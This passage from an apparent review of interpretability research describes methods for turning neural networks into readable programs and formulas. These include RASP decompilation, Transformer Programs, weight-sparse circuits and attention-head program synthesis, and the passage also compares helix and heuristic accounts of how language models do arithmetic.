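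For 32 of 62 tasks, MIPS wrote a program that was right every time. Michaud and colleagues had kept only tasks that a recurrent network learned perfectly, so the remaining 30 were failures of extraction. They describe two main kinds of failure. In some networks the hidden states were nearly discrete, but noise or non-linearity put a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula fit it. Other networks stored information in continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot represent. This happened on tasks that require finding the most frequent number so far.

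They gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model current in early 2024. It received example inputs and outputs but not the networks, and it solved 30 tasks, including 11 that MIPS had failed on. One of those 11 was to report the largest number seen so far. A short program therefore matches that network's behaviour perfectly, although MIPS could not find one in the network's hidden states. GPT-4 Turbo's program describes the task but doesn't show how the network does it. A successful MIPS program has variables that correspond to the network's own states, although the formulas that update them need not match the network's arithmetic.

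### Translating a transformer into RASP

A transformer has no single hidden state that it updates item by item, so describing it takes a different kind of program. RASP is a programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer. A "select" operation assigns each position attention weights over the earlier ones, an "aggregate" operation averages information using those weights, and an element-wise operation changes each position's information separately, as an MLP layer does.

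In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate trained transformers into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP. They first translate the transformer exactly, then shorten the resulting program. Their method requires no special training, unlike methods that build transformers to be readable from the start.

Layer normalisation is the obstacle to an exact translation. It subtracts the average of the entries in each token's vector and divides by their standard deviation. The divisor changes with the input, which mixes information from different sources. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by fixed numbers. They prove that if this leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, a D-RASP program gives exactly the same output as the model on every input, and they can write that program down from the weights. In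 practice the replacement is usually approximate.

The translation relies on each layer adding to the running vector, which makes the vector a sum of contributions. The program can give each contribution its own variable, based on the route it took through the model. It starts with two variables, one for the token at a position and one for the position itself. These are much easier to read than the raw entries of the vector.

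But the number of routes grows rapidly with depth. In a layer with four attention heads, each head adds a new version of every existing variable, which makes five times as many variables. Splitting the MLP's work by input doubles that number, so each layer multiplies the variables by ten. Because attention compares variables in pairs, each further layer multiplies the number of lines by about a hundred. A one-layer model with four heads becomes a program of 56 lines. A four-layer model with four heads per layer becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines, which matches the model perfectly but is too long to explain anything to a human reader.

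Huang and colleagues shorten the program by causal pruning. They attach an adjustable gate to each connection and train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the predictions close to the original model's. A closed connection contributes either nothing or a constant. Because they cannot write out millions of lines, they prune groups of lines first and expand only the groups that remain.

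Next they try to replace the learned weights in the remaining lines with primitives, which are simple operations from a library. A primitive might be "look at the previous position" or "look for the same token" for attention, or "keep only the largest entry" for an MLP. They accept a replacement only if the program still matches the model. If no primitive works for an attention or output table, they try to replace it with a table made up mostly of zeros and small whole numbers. An MLP without a matching primitive stays in the program, and a person has to work out what it does from examples.

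### Three lines for the most frequent character

One task is to name the most frequent character in a string. Pruning reduced both the 56-line program and the one with 16,201,616 lines to three lines that do the following:

```
shares     = average of the token vectors, all positions equal
scores     = each character's share, as its score
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

Each token vector has a 1 in the entry for the character at its position and 0 in all others. For the string "babcb", with entries in the order a, b, c and the start and end markers ignored, the five vectors are (0,1,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) and (0,1,0). Their average is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), which gives each character's share of the string. The second line uses these shares as scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because b has the highest score, it is the most likely answer.

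Pruning had removed the MLP layers and everything that compares tokens or uses their positions. A reader can see from the three lines that neither the order of the characters nor the length of the string matters. The program also suggests that the network might struggle when the shares of a's and b's are close. In a string of 100 characters with 51 a's and 49 b's, they differ by only 0.02.

Other programs are nearly as short. To copy a string in which no character repeats, one network records the preceding character at each position. It then finds the position whose preceding character matches the current one and outputs the character at that position. The attention heads that complete "Aunt" with "Sally" use the same method. The program for checking brackets nested up to four deep calculates the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. There is exactly one start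 marker, so its share corresponds to a count of one. Another opening bracket is allowed if the share of opening brackets exceeds the share of closing brackets by less than four times the start marker's share.

Some programs are harder to read. In the number-sorting program, the first step looks for numbers slightly larger than the current one. No library primitive matched the weights, so Huang and colleagues had to interpret them from heat maps.

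### Short programs and longer inputs

Huang and colleagues wanted to test the conjecture that a transformer trained on short inputs will handle longer ones, an ability called length generalisation, if a short RASP program solves the task. One possible reason is that the network learns such a program. They trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens, tested them on inputs of 51 to 150, and then tried to decompile the networks. The tasks were either algorithms, such as sorting, or formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule), for which the network had to indicate which characters could come next.

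| Type of task | Handled longer inputs? | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithm | no | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | no | 3 | 0 |

Decompilation worked for 17 of the 22 tasks on which the network generalised and for none of the six on which it didn't. If the 17 successes had been spread at random over the 28 tasks, the chance of none falling on those six would have been about 1 in 800. The link between generalisation and decompilation is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, although the networks were small and Huang and colleagues kept only the one that generalised best for each task.

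These counts depend on what qualifies as a success. Huang and colleagues chose the shortest program that gave the same predictions as the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs, a threshold they say they set by common sense. It is stricter for tasks with longer outputs, because one differing token makes the whole input count as a mismatch. When the task is to copy a string of 50 characters, matching 90 per cent of strings means matching about 99.8 per cent of single characters, if mismatches are independent. When the task is to find the most frequent character, the answer is a single token, so a program could pass and still differ from the network on that token for one string in ten. Two passing programs could disagree with each other on up to a fifth of inputs, but in practice Huang and colleagues found that different training runs and pruning settings often led to similar programs.

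Nor does a high match prove that the program contains everything the network uses, because pruning can drop an attention head that duplicates another.

### What a failed decompilation means

Huang and colleagues treat their method's failures on non-generalising networks as evidence about the networks, not as flaws in the method. They think such networks probably rely on tangled rules of thumb, so there is no short program to find.

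The way they measured the match weakens this argument. They compared programs and networks on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including lengths at which the non-generalising networks make mistakes. A program had to reproduce those mistakes too, and they may follow no simple rule even if the network uses a simple method on familiar inputs. Huang and colleagues checked this by decompiling some networks on the training lengths alone. Some of them then yielded programs, so the original failure to decompile them did not show that their mechanisms were tangled throughout. Others still could not be decompiled, although they performed well at those lengths, which is better evidence for a tangled mechanism.

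The networks for five formal languages that generalised but did not decompile are harder to explain in this way. Either the method missed short programs in these networks, or a network can generalise without containing one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail on a network that contains a short program, for instance because the fixed replacement for layer normalisation does not work. That replacement failed for brackets nested up to three deep, while the networks for depths of two, four and twelve all decompiled. The three-deep task also has a short program, though the network trained on it may have learned something else.

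If a decompiler fails on a single network, the network may contain no short program, or the decompiler may have missed it. The same ambiguity arises when PySR finds no good formula. Testing the decompiler on networks known to contain a short program could help to separate the two explanations. A compiler called Tracr can produce such networks by turning RASP programs into transformer weights, and a failure on those would be due to the decompiler. Success on compiled networks would not guarantee success on trained ones, however, because trained networks may store the same program in a much messier form.

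## Training networks that can be read as programs

Researchers can restrict a network before training so that whatever it learns translates directly into code, formulas or a small diagram. They then don't have to search a trained network for a short program that may not exist. This approach is close to Rudin's call for readable models. Restricted networks are harder to train than ordinary ones because training makes many tiny adjustments to weights, while a program consists of all-or-nothing choices, such as which variable to read. They are also often less accurate or need more computation.

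### Transformers that turn into Python

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers that a script can convert into Python. A Transformer Program keeps each piece of information in its own slot, like a named variable with a fixed set of possible values, whereas an ordinary transformer mixes information in one running vector. An attention head reads a few chosen slots, copies a value from a single position, and writes it to a new slot. An MLP layer acts as a lookup table. If it reads two variables with eight possible values each, 64 entries describe it completely.

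Training cannot move a network gradually from reading one slot to reading another, because there are no intermediate options. Friedman and colleagues therefore gave each option a probability and adjusted the probabilities. During training, the network made random choices that slightly blended the options, and the blending decreased over time. After training, they fixed each choice at its most probable option. The Python program gives exactly the same outputs as this finished network.

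One network had to continue strings such as "a1b2b2a" with the number that followed the last letter when it appeared earlier, which is 1 in this example. Its program uses the same two-step method that completes "Aunt" with "Sally", and it made no mistakes on the test strings.

Friedman and colleagues also tried seven standard tasks, such as reversing and sorting, on inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. The best programs were more than 99 per cent accurate on five tasks. The worst result was 75.7 per cent, for listing the characters of a string in order of frequency. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, and the gap grew to more than 50 percentage points with longer inputs and larger vocabularies. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training, because a person can write a perfect Transformer Program for many tasks where training fails to find one.

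A network that converts exactly into a program can still produce a long one. One program that sorts up to eight tokens is about 300 lines long, not counting the weights of its final layer. It gathers partial evidence about which token belongs at each position. For example, one head checks for a 4 when the network is filling a late position, and finding one makes 4 a likelier answer at positions three to six. A programmer can follow every line in a debugger, but no single idea explains why the program as a whole sorts its input.

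The restriction did no visible harm on one practical task, labelling the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. The Transformer Program scored 76.1 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed names and false alarms. An ordinary transformer scored 70.5, and giving each word its most common label scored 66.2. However, both networks were small and learned from only about 14,000 sentences, which may have lowered the ordinary transformer's score more.

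### Formulas from the Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents the Discrete Transformer, which can also handle quantities that are not whole numbers. Each of its slots holds a single number. Its attention heads only copy numbers from one position to another. The arithmetic happens in tiny MLPs, which normally take two numbers and return one, and in a weighted sum at the end.

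At the start of training, each part reads a blend of the available numbers. A setting called temperature controls how even the blend is, and it falls from 10 to 0.1 during training. If two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, a softmax at temperature 10 weights them about 52 to 48, and at temperature 0.1 it gives the higher one more than 99.99 per cent. This lets training try many options early and settle on one later. Zhang and colleagues found that the error fell first and the choices settled afterwards.

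They then extract a program from the trained network. For each attention head, they test whether it always looks back by the same number of positions or always picks the largest or smallest number in a window. PySR finds a formula for each tiny MLP, a manageable search because each MLP has only two inputs. A script then assembles these parts into a program, working backwards from the output.

One task is to report whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. With x for the current bit and y for the one before it, the extracted program computes

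m = 3.57(x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56m + 0.17x + 0.17y

Multiplied out, this is almost exactly x + y − 2xy, which equals 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match.

The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. MIPS, which turns recurrent networks into Python, managed 21 of the same 24. Both figures overstate how well the methods work, because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules PySR's standard operations cannot express, and MIPS had failed on nearly half of the tasks in its original test. The Discrete Transformer's clearest failures were division by three (67 per cent accurate) and a physics task on magnetism (2 per cent). It reached 99 per cent on binary addition, where a carry can travel along the whole number. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that passing information along in this way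 may take more layers as the input grows.

Unlike MIPS, the Discrete Transformer also produced accurate programs for five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the motion of a damped spring.

### Networks made of curves

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, use only addition and functions of one variable. In an ordinary network, each connection multiplies a number by a weight, and the neuron at its end applies a fixed curve to the total. *A Benchmarking Study of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Tabular Data* (2024) explains that in a KAN, each connection has its own adjustable curve and the nodes only add. Training gradually changes the shapes of the curves, using the same method that adjusts ordinary weights. Afterwards, a user can plot each curve, look for a known function that matches it, such as a sine or a square, and write the network out as a formula.

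KANs take their name partly from the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. He proved a theorem, which *A Unified Benchmark of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) summarises, that one-variable functions and addition are enough to build any continuous function of several variables. Multiplication, for instance, needs only sums and squares:

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

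The theorem guarantees continuous curves, but they may not resemble any named function. There can also be many of them. For n inputs, the theorem uses a middle layer of 2n + 1 nodes, so a network of that shape has (n + 1)(2n + 1) curves, which is 15 for two inputs and 861 for twenty.

*KAN or MLP* (2024) compared KANs with ordinary MLPs that had the same number of weights or used the same amount of computation. KANs did better only at representing symbolic formulas, and MLPs usually did better on other tasks. MLPs that used B-splines, the adjustable curves found in KANs, matched or beat KANs on formulas too. So the KANs' advantage on formulas seems to come from the curves themselves, not from placing them on the connections.

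A later comparison, *Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026), favours KANs but did not give the two networks equal computation. On a wine-classification task, the KAN was 98.4 per cent accurate and the MLP 96.3 per cent, but the KAN used more than five times as much computation. For cubing a number, the MLP used over 100 times more computation than the KAN, yet its mean squared error was about 2,600, compared with 15 for the KAN. An MLP of adequate size can fit such a simple curve well, so the researchers probably trained or configured this one poorly.

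### Setting most weights to zero

The designs so far restrict what each part of a network can compute. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restrict the number of connections. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections can read and write only a few entries of the running vector, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many entries.

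They tested the models on 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that still gave the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. They deleted the other parts of the model by fixing each one at its average activity. Circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code about equally well. The circuit alone was enough to preserve performance on the task, and removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

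The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point at which one of them reads from or writes to the running vector. It works like this:

1. In the first MLP layer, a "quote detector" neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A "quote type" neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the quote detector's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the quote type from there.
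3. A positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value a single one.

The main components of this circuit have 41 connections, 32 of which play no part in this task. A researcher took roughly a day to understand a circuit of this kind.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This explanation predicts that the model will mistake long nested lists for flat ones, because the average falls as the list gets longer. If each open bracket contributes 1, two of them among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 tokens give only 0.02, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues confirmed the prediction in the complete sparse model, and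 found that ordinary models of similar ability make the same mistake. However, their outline of the circuit omits 59 further attention channels and neurons.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Setting a larger share of the weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In an online comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says that having to train a new model is a downside the team accepts in return for clean circuits.

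### Small circuits that mislead

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work using small models trained on children's stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, but some of these circuits did not describe what the full model does.

One task was to complete sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her", whichever matched the gender of the first name. Drori used only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders to search for circuits. On those sentences, a circuit can also find the answer by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Many of the circuits did this, and gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent in such cases, so it could not have been using the same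 rule.

Drori also invented a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes achieved over 95 per cent accuracy, while ordinary pronouns needed about 10 for a similar result. So deleting the right nodes can create a behaviour that the full model does not have. Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits, but Drori concedes that these may be less faithful.

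These results weaken the 16-fold figure as evidence about how sparse models work, because that figure comes from the same kind of search. The bracket explanation has better support because it correctly predicted mistakes by the full model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain single weights instead of choosing tasks to study. They switched off one weight, recorded the positions in the text where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short Python function to pick out those positions. They then switched the weight back on only at the positions the function picked out. An explanation passed if this restored at least three quarters of the weight's effect, switching the weight on everywhere else instead restored at most a quarter, and the function picked out at most half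 of all positions. On new text, 15.0 per cent of the nonzero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model reliably passed, as did 9.6 per cent in one of Drori's sparse models. In two ordinary models the rates were 1.5 and 0.4 per cent. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no such explanation.

Limiting how many neurons are active at once may be a less demanding restriction. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active for any token. A language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron and used it to guess which new passages would activate that neuron. Its guesses were right 86.6 per cent of the time for the sparse model's neurons and 60.5 per cent for those of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, where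 chance was 50 per cent. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary one.

None of these follow-ups trained a larger weight-sparse model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of the field, still describes keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

### From a restricted network to an ordinary one

The restrictions on a network can determine which program it learns. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to find the larger of two numbers, which it normally did with arithmetic in its tiny MLPs. When they removed the MLPs, it learned an attention head that picks out the larger number directly. Both programs are correct, but neither shows which method an ordinary transformer would use.

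Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse models to ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate the activity of each into that of the other at every layer. The training rewarded accurate predictions even when a run started in one model and finished in the other. They then changed one node in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model. Switching the node for quote type from double to single made the ordinary model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar change to a node that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

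These two experiments, on four-layer models, show that the bridges can find activity in an ordinary model that influences the expected answer. They do not show that the ordinary model processes this activity in the same steps, and some agreement is expected because the researchers trained the sparse model to match it. The shared mistake on long lists is more independent evidence because it also appeared in ordinary models without bridges.

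Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to interpret the most advanced models fully this way. They propose building readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and looking for the same circuit patterns in larger ordinary models. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Their quotation-mark circuit shows that 12 nodes are enough to close a string, but a model in which researchers can find those nodes requires extra computation. An ordinary model may close strings in the same way, but its training did not favor that method.

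## Describing parts of language models with code and equations

Companies train most language models without restrictions that would make them readable. Researchers can still replace one part of such a model at a time with a program or an equation and measure how much worse the predictions get. A small decline doesn't prove that the substitute explains the part, because deleting some parts entirely also makes the predictions only slightly worse.

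### Python programs for attention heads

For every token in a text, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can take information from. In "The cat sat", the weights for "sat" might be 0.7 on "The", 0.3 on "cat" and 0 on "sat" itself. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python programs that predict these weights from the text alone.

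1. They ran the model under study on simple children's stories and recorded every head's weights.
2. They summarised a head's largest weights in a prompt and asked Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, for a Python function that reproduces the pattern.
3. They scored the function against the real weights, gave Claude examples of its best and worst predictions, and asked for one revision.
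4. They kept whichever version scored higher on other stories.

This produced 1,664 programs, one for every attention head in BERT-base, GPT-2-small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. It cost about $150, or nine cents per program.

The score is called intersection over union, or IoU. For each pair of tokens it compares the real weight with the predicted one:

IoU = sum of the smaller weights / sum of the larger weights

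Suppose a program predicts that "sat" puts all its weight on the first token, giving the row (1, 0, 0), but the true row is (0.7, 0.3, 0). The smaller weights at each position add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the score is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. Here the program put 30 per cent of the weight on the wrong token. In general, if it misplaces a share d of the weight, the score is (1 − d)/(1 + d), so a score of 0.79 means that about 12 per cent is misplaced.

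Hayes and colleagues scored each head's own program, and also looked for the best match among all the programs written for that model. Their paper gives two sets of averages for the best match:

| Model | Heads | Own program | Best program (main text) | Best program (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 144 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3B | 672 | not tested | 0.79 | not tested |

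The appendix figures for GPT-2 and TinyLlama are probably the right ones, since they agree with the gains of 0.15 and 0.39 that the main text reports from choosing the best program instead of a head's own program. BERT's heads, which can also take information from later tokens, were the hardest to match.

For 95.8 per cent of GPT-2's heads and 99.9 per cent of TinyLlama's, the best program was one Claude had written for a different head. The programs therefore work more like a collection of stock patterns, from which a search picks the closest match, than like explanations of particular heads.

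### Running the model with programs inside

To test whether the programs can replace the heads, Hayes and colleagues overwrote the heads' weights with the programs' predictions while the model was running, starting with the best-matched heads. In the best case, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by an average of 16 per cent on the same kind of stories that Claude had worked from.

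Giving heads programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends to the first token, raised perplexity by more than 1,000 per cent before a tenth of the heads had changed. This is a weak baseline, because a wrong program feeds misleading information to every later layer. Deleting the heads is a stronger baseline. The correctly matched programs did better than deletion at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, but in TinyLlama there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted.

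Hayes and colleagues think many of the first heads they replaced were attention sinks. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when there is nothing useful to fetch, and a sink typically puts nearly all its weight on the first token. A one-line program can match this pattern almost perfectly, so these heads scored highly and were replaced early, but the model hardly needs them. The share of heads that programs can replace therefore overstates the share whose work the programs explain.

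The same problem affects the tests on question answering. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, programs could replace 30 to 40 per cent of heads without a significant loss, and the paper concludes that they "almost completely capture the functional role" of that many heads. But deleting the same heads preserved scores about as well, up to roughly half the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. In those models, a steady score therefore doesn't show that a program explains a head, because the head may not be needed to answer the questions. Each set had only 200 questions, so chance alone can move a score by several points.

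Even a program that perfectly predicted which tokens a head takes information from would not describe what information the head passes on. That depends on the head's remaining weights. For the heads that complete "Aunt" with "Sally", a program could use the rule "find the earlier 'Aunt' and attend to the next word", but the model's own weights would still have to turn that word into a prediction.

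Some programs are also short because they rely on other software for the difficult part. They could call spaCy, a language library with trained grammar parsers. A program for "attend to the subject of the verb" takes only a line or two if spaCy finds the subject, but it doesn't explain how the model's earlier layers find it.

### Equations in place of MLP layers

Tan and colleagues replaced the other main part of a transformer, the MLP layers, in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba. Each of its 28 MLP layers takes in 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536, far too many for PySR, so they reduced both with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most and describes each vector by its position along them. They kept 32 components of the input and 8 of the output. PySR fitted eight formulas, one per output component, to 6,000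 samples.

They measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, where the original model scored 10.79. For comparison, they deleted the same layers. In another test, they kept the original MLP but compressed its input to 32 components and its output to 8. The table gives the rise in perplexity.

| Layers changed | Formulas | Compression only | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
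| 3 | 1.651 | 1.653 | 2.249 |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 |

A rise of 0.444 is only about 4 per cent, but deleting the layer causes a rise of just 0.565, so the formulas recover about a fifth of what the layer contributes. Part of that fifth may be the layer's average output, which the PCA step adds back regardless of what the formulas contain. Replacing the layer with a constant would have tested this, but Tan and colleagues did not do so.

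The paper says that the formulas consistently do better than compression alone, but also that the two raise perplexity by nearly the same amount at most points, so that compression is the real bottleneck. These claims don't fit together well. The results support the first, since the formulas had lower perplexity for every number of layers from one to ten. The increases were nearly the same only up to three layers. With ten layers, compression alone raised perplexity three times as much as the formulas did.

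The comparison favours the formulas somewhat, because Tan and colleagues replaced layers in an order that suited the formulas. When layers were replaced one at a time, the formulas did better than compression alone in 14 of the 28 layers and worse in the other 14. The gap in the table opens at the fourth layer replaced, where the formulas had a large lead (0.455 against 0.666). The order cannot explain the gap at ten layers, since nine of those ten would also have been among the first ten chosen to suit compression alone. A likelier reason is that PySR fitted its formulas to compressed inputs, which the original MLP never received in training. If so, the formulas are better adapted to the compression but do not describe the MLP any better.

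In the model's second layer the formulas failed completely. They raised perplexity by nearly 2,000, compared with 4.8 for compression alone.

Formulas run faster than an MLP, and Tan and colleagues report that models with one to seven replaced layers offer some of the best trade-offs between speed and perplexity for their size. Their measurements support this only up to four layers. With five layers replaced, the model has the same perplexity as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (14.21), but Llama runs 14 per cent faster.

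A more basic problem with these formulas as explanations is that a reader doesn't know what their variables mean. The variables in the law of gravitation are familiar quantities, masses and a distance. Here a variable such as x7 is a weighted sum of 1,536 numbers, with weights that PCA finds by looking for directions in which the activity varies a lot. A formula like x7 · x12 + 0.4 would count as very simple by PySR's measure, but nobody could use it to say what the layer does with a sentence about basketball without first working out what x7 and x12 stand for, and they may not stand for anything a person has a name for. The complexity measure also leaves out the 61,440 numbers that define the 40 components.

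### Adding on a helix

Arithmetic is a better place to look for readable variables, because researchers know which quantities a model needs. Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to a model's answers, but two other research groups looked inside language models and came to different conclusions about how the models do arithmetic.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with six to eight billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. The models added whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of the sums right and Llama 98 per cent. In each model, the activity at a number's token closely followed a combination of nine quantities: the number a itself, and

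cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each value of T, called a period, puts the numbers on a circle. As a number increases from 0 to 99, its position moves steadily along a line while going round the circles, tracing a helix. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 2 separates odd from even.

To add two numbers, the model could add their angles on each circle. For 27 + 35, on the circle with period 10, 27 is at seven tenths of a turn and 35 is at five tenths. Together they make one full turn and two tenths, so the last digit is 2. On the circle with period 100, 27 hundredths and 35 hundredths of a turn make 62 hundredths, so the last two digits are 62. Nanda and colleagues found this method, called the Clock algorithm, in a small network trained only on modular addition. It has since been proposed for models trained on ordinary text.

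Kantamneni and Tegmark traced addition through the layers of GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the possible answers.

In their main causal test, they ran GPT-J on a sum with a first number other than a, replaced the activity at that number's token with the fitted helix for a, and measured how much the score for the answer a + b rose. In the best layer it rose by 7.21. Copying over the complete activity for a raised it by 8.34, and using nine PCA components raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so having nine adjustable quantities does not by itself explain the result. Removing the helix from the activity did about as much damage as removing all the activity at that token.

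This is good evidence that the models store numbers in this form and use it for adding. The evidence for the Clock algorithm is weaker. Activity at the last token resembles a helix for a + b, and in some layers of GPT-J this nine-quantity description worked better than 27 PCA components. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one. They suspect that the MLPs use the same trigonometric rules as the small network that Nanda and colleagues studied. The helix for a + b fitted less well in Llama, and they think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

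### Adding with many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models have no single method for arithmetic. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and described a "bag of heuristics", a large set of narrow rules that each make some answers a little more likely.

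A neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other properties, such as whether the first number is even. Several of these rules together can narrow down the answer, although no single rule gives it. If one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180 and another raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 are raised by both.

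They first found the attention heads and MLPs that matter for arithmetic. This circuit kept 96 per cent of the model's performance when everything else was fixed at its average activity, by a measure based on the score of the right answer. For each operation, they then took the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers, 3,200 in total, and compared each neuron's activity with rules they had drawn up by looking at examples. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the sums that most activated it overlapped by more than 60 per cent with the sums the rule covers. By this standard, 91 per cent of the neurons followed at least one rule.

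Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the rules matter with two ablation experiments. In the first, they switched off all the neurons for one rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent on the sums the rule covers, and by less on other sums. In the second, they used the rules to predict which neurons a particular sum depends on. Switching off those neurons lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number from unrelated rules. In Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even early in training.

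The rules explain the models' mistakes less well. Sums that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than sums it got right, but those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the right answer.

### How far the two accounts conflict

Much of the evidence fits both the account based on narrow rules and the one based on circles. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 2 follows a narrow rule, but a neuron that reads the circle with period 10 would be expected to respond the same way. Kantamneni and Tegmark found such periodic patterns in GPT-J's important neurons. When they replaced the inputs of those neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about 75 per cent of its performance.

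The accounts differ on whether the model first calculates a representation of the sum, which the neurons then use. The ablation experiments of Nikankin and colleagues don't settle this, because removing the neurons that promote an answer would also damage a model that uses the Clock. GPT-J's errors don't settle it either. Of its wrong numbers, 46 per cent are exactly 10 too low and 28 per cent are exactly 10 too high. A strong signal on the circle with period 10 would produce this pattern, but so would good rules for last digits combined with poor rules for ranges. A direct test would either find the step that turns two helices into one or show that the rules work without it.

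The accounts also cover different arithmetic problems. The helix account describes adding two numbers below 100. GPT-J appears to represent three-digit numbers differently, and in three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than an equal number of PCA components. Nikankin and colleagues included larger numbers and all four operations, and found that about 45 per cent of the neurons important for each operation were not important for the others. GPT-J may add small numbers with something close to a Clock, while Llama may rely on a more varied set of rules.

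The helix account is far shorter than the rule-based one, with nine quantities and one operation in place of thousands of neurons. But its brevity depends on that operation, which nobody has located. The categories in the rule-based account came from people looking for patterns they could recognise, a bias that Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge.

### Counting the characters in a line

Many old emails and text files have lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a language model has to predict when the next word no longer fits, although it receives tokens and not individual characters. A short program can state the task:

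```
if characters_so_far + 1 + length(next_word) > line_width:
    start a new line
```

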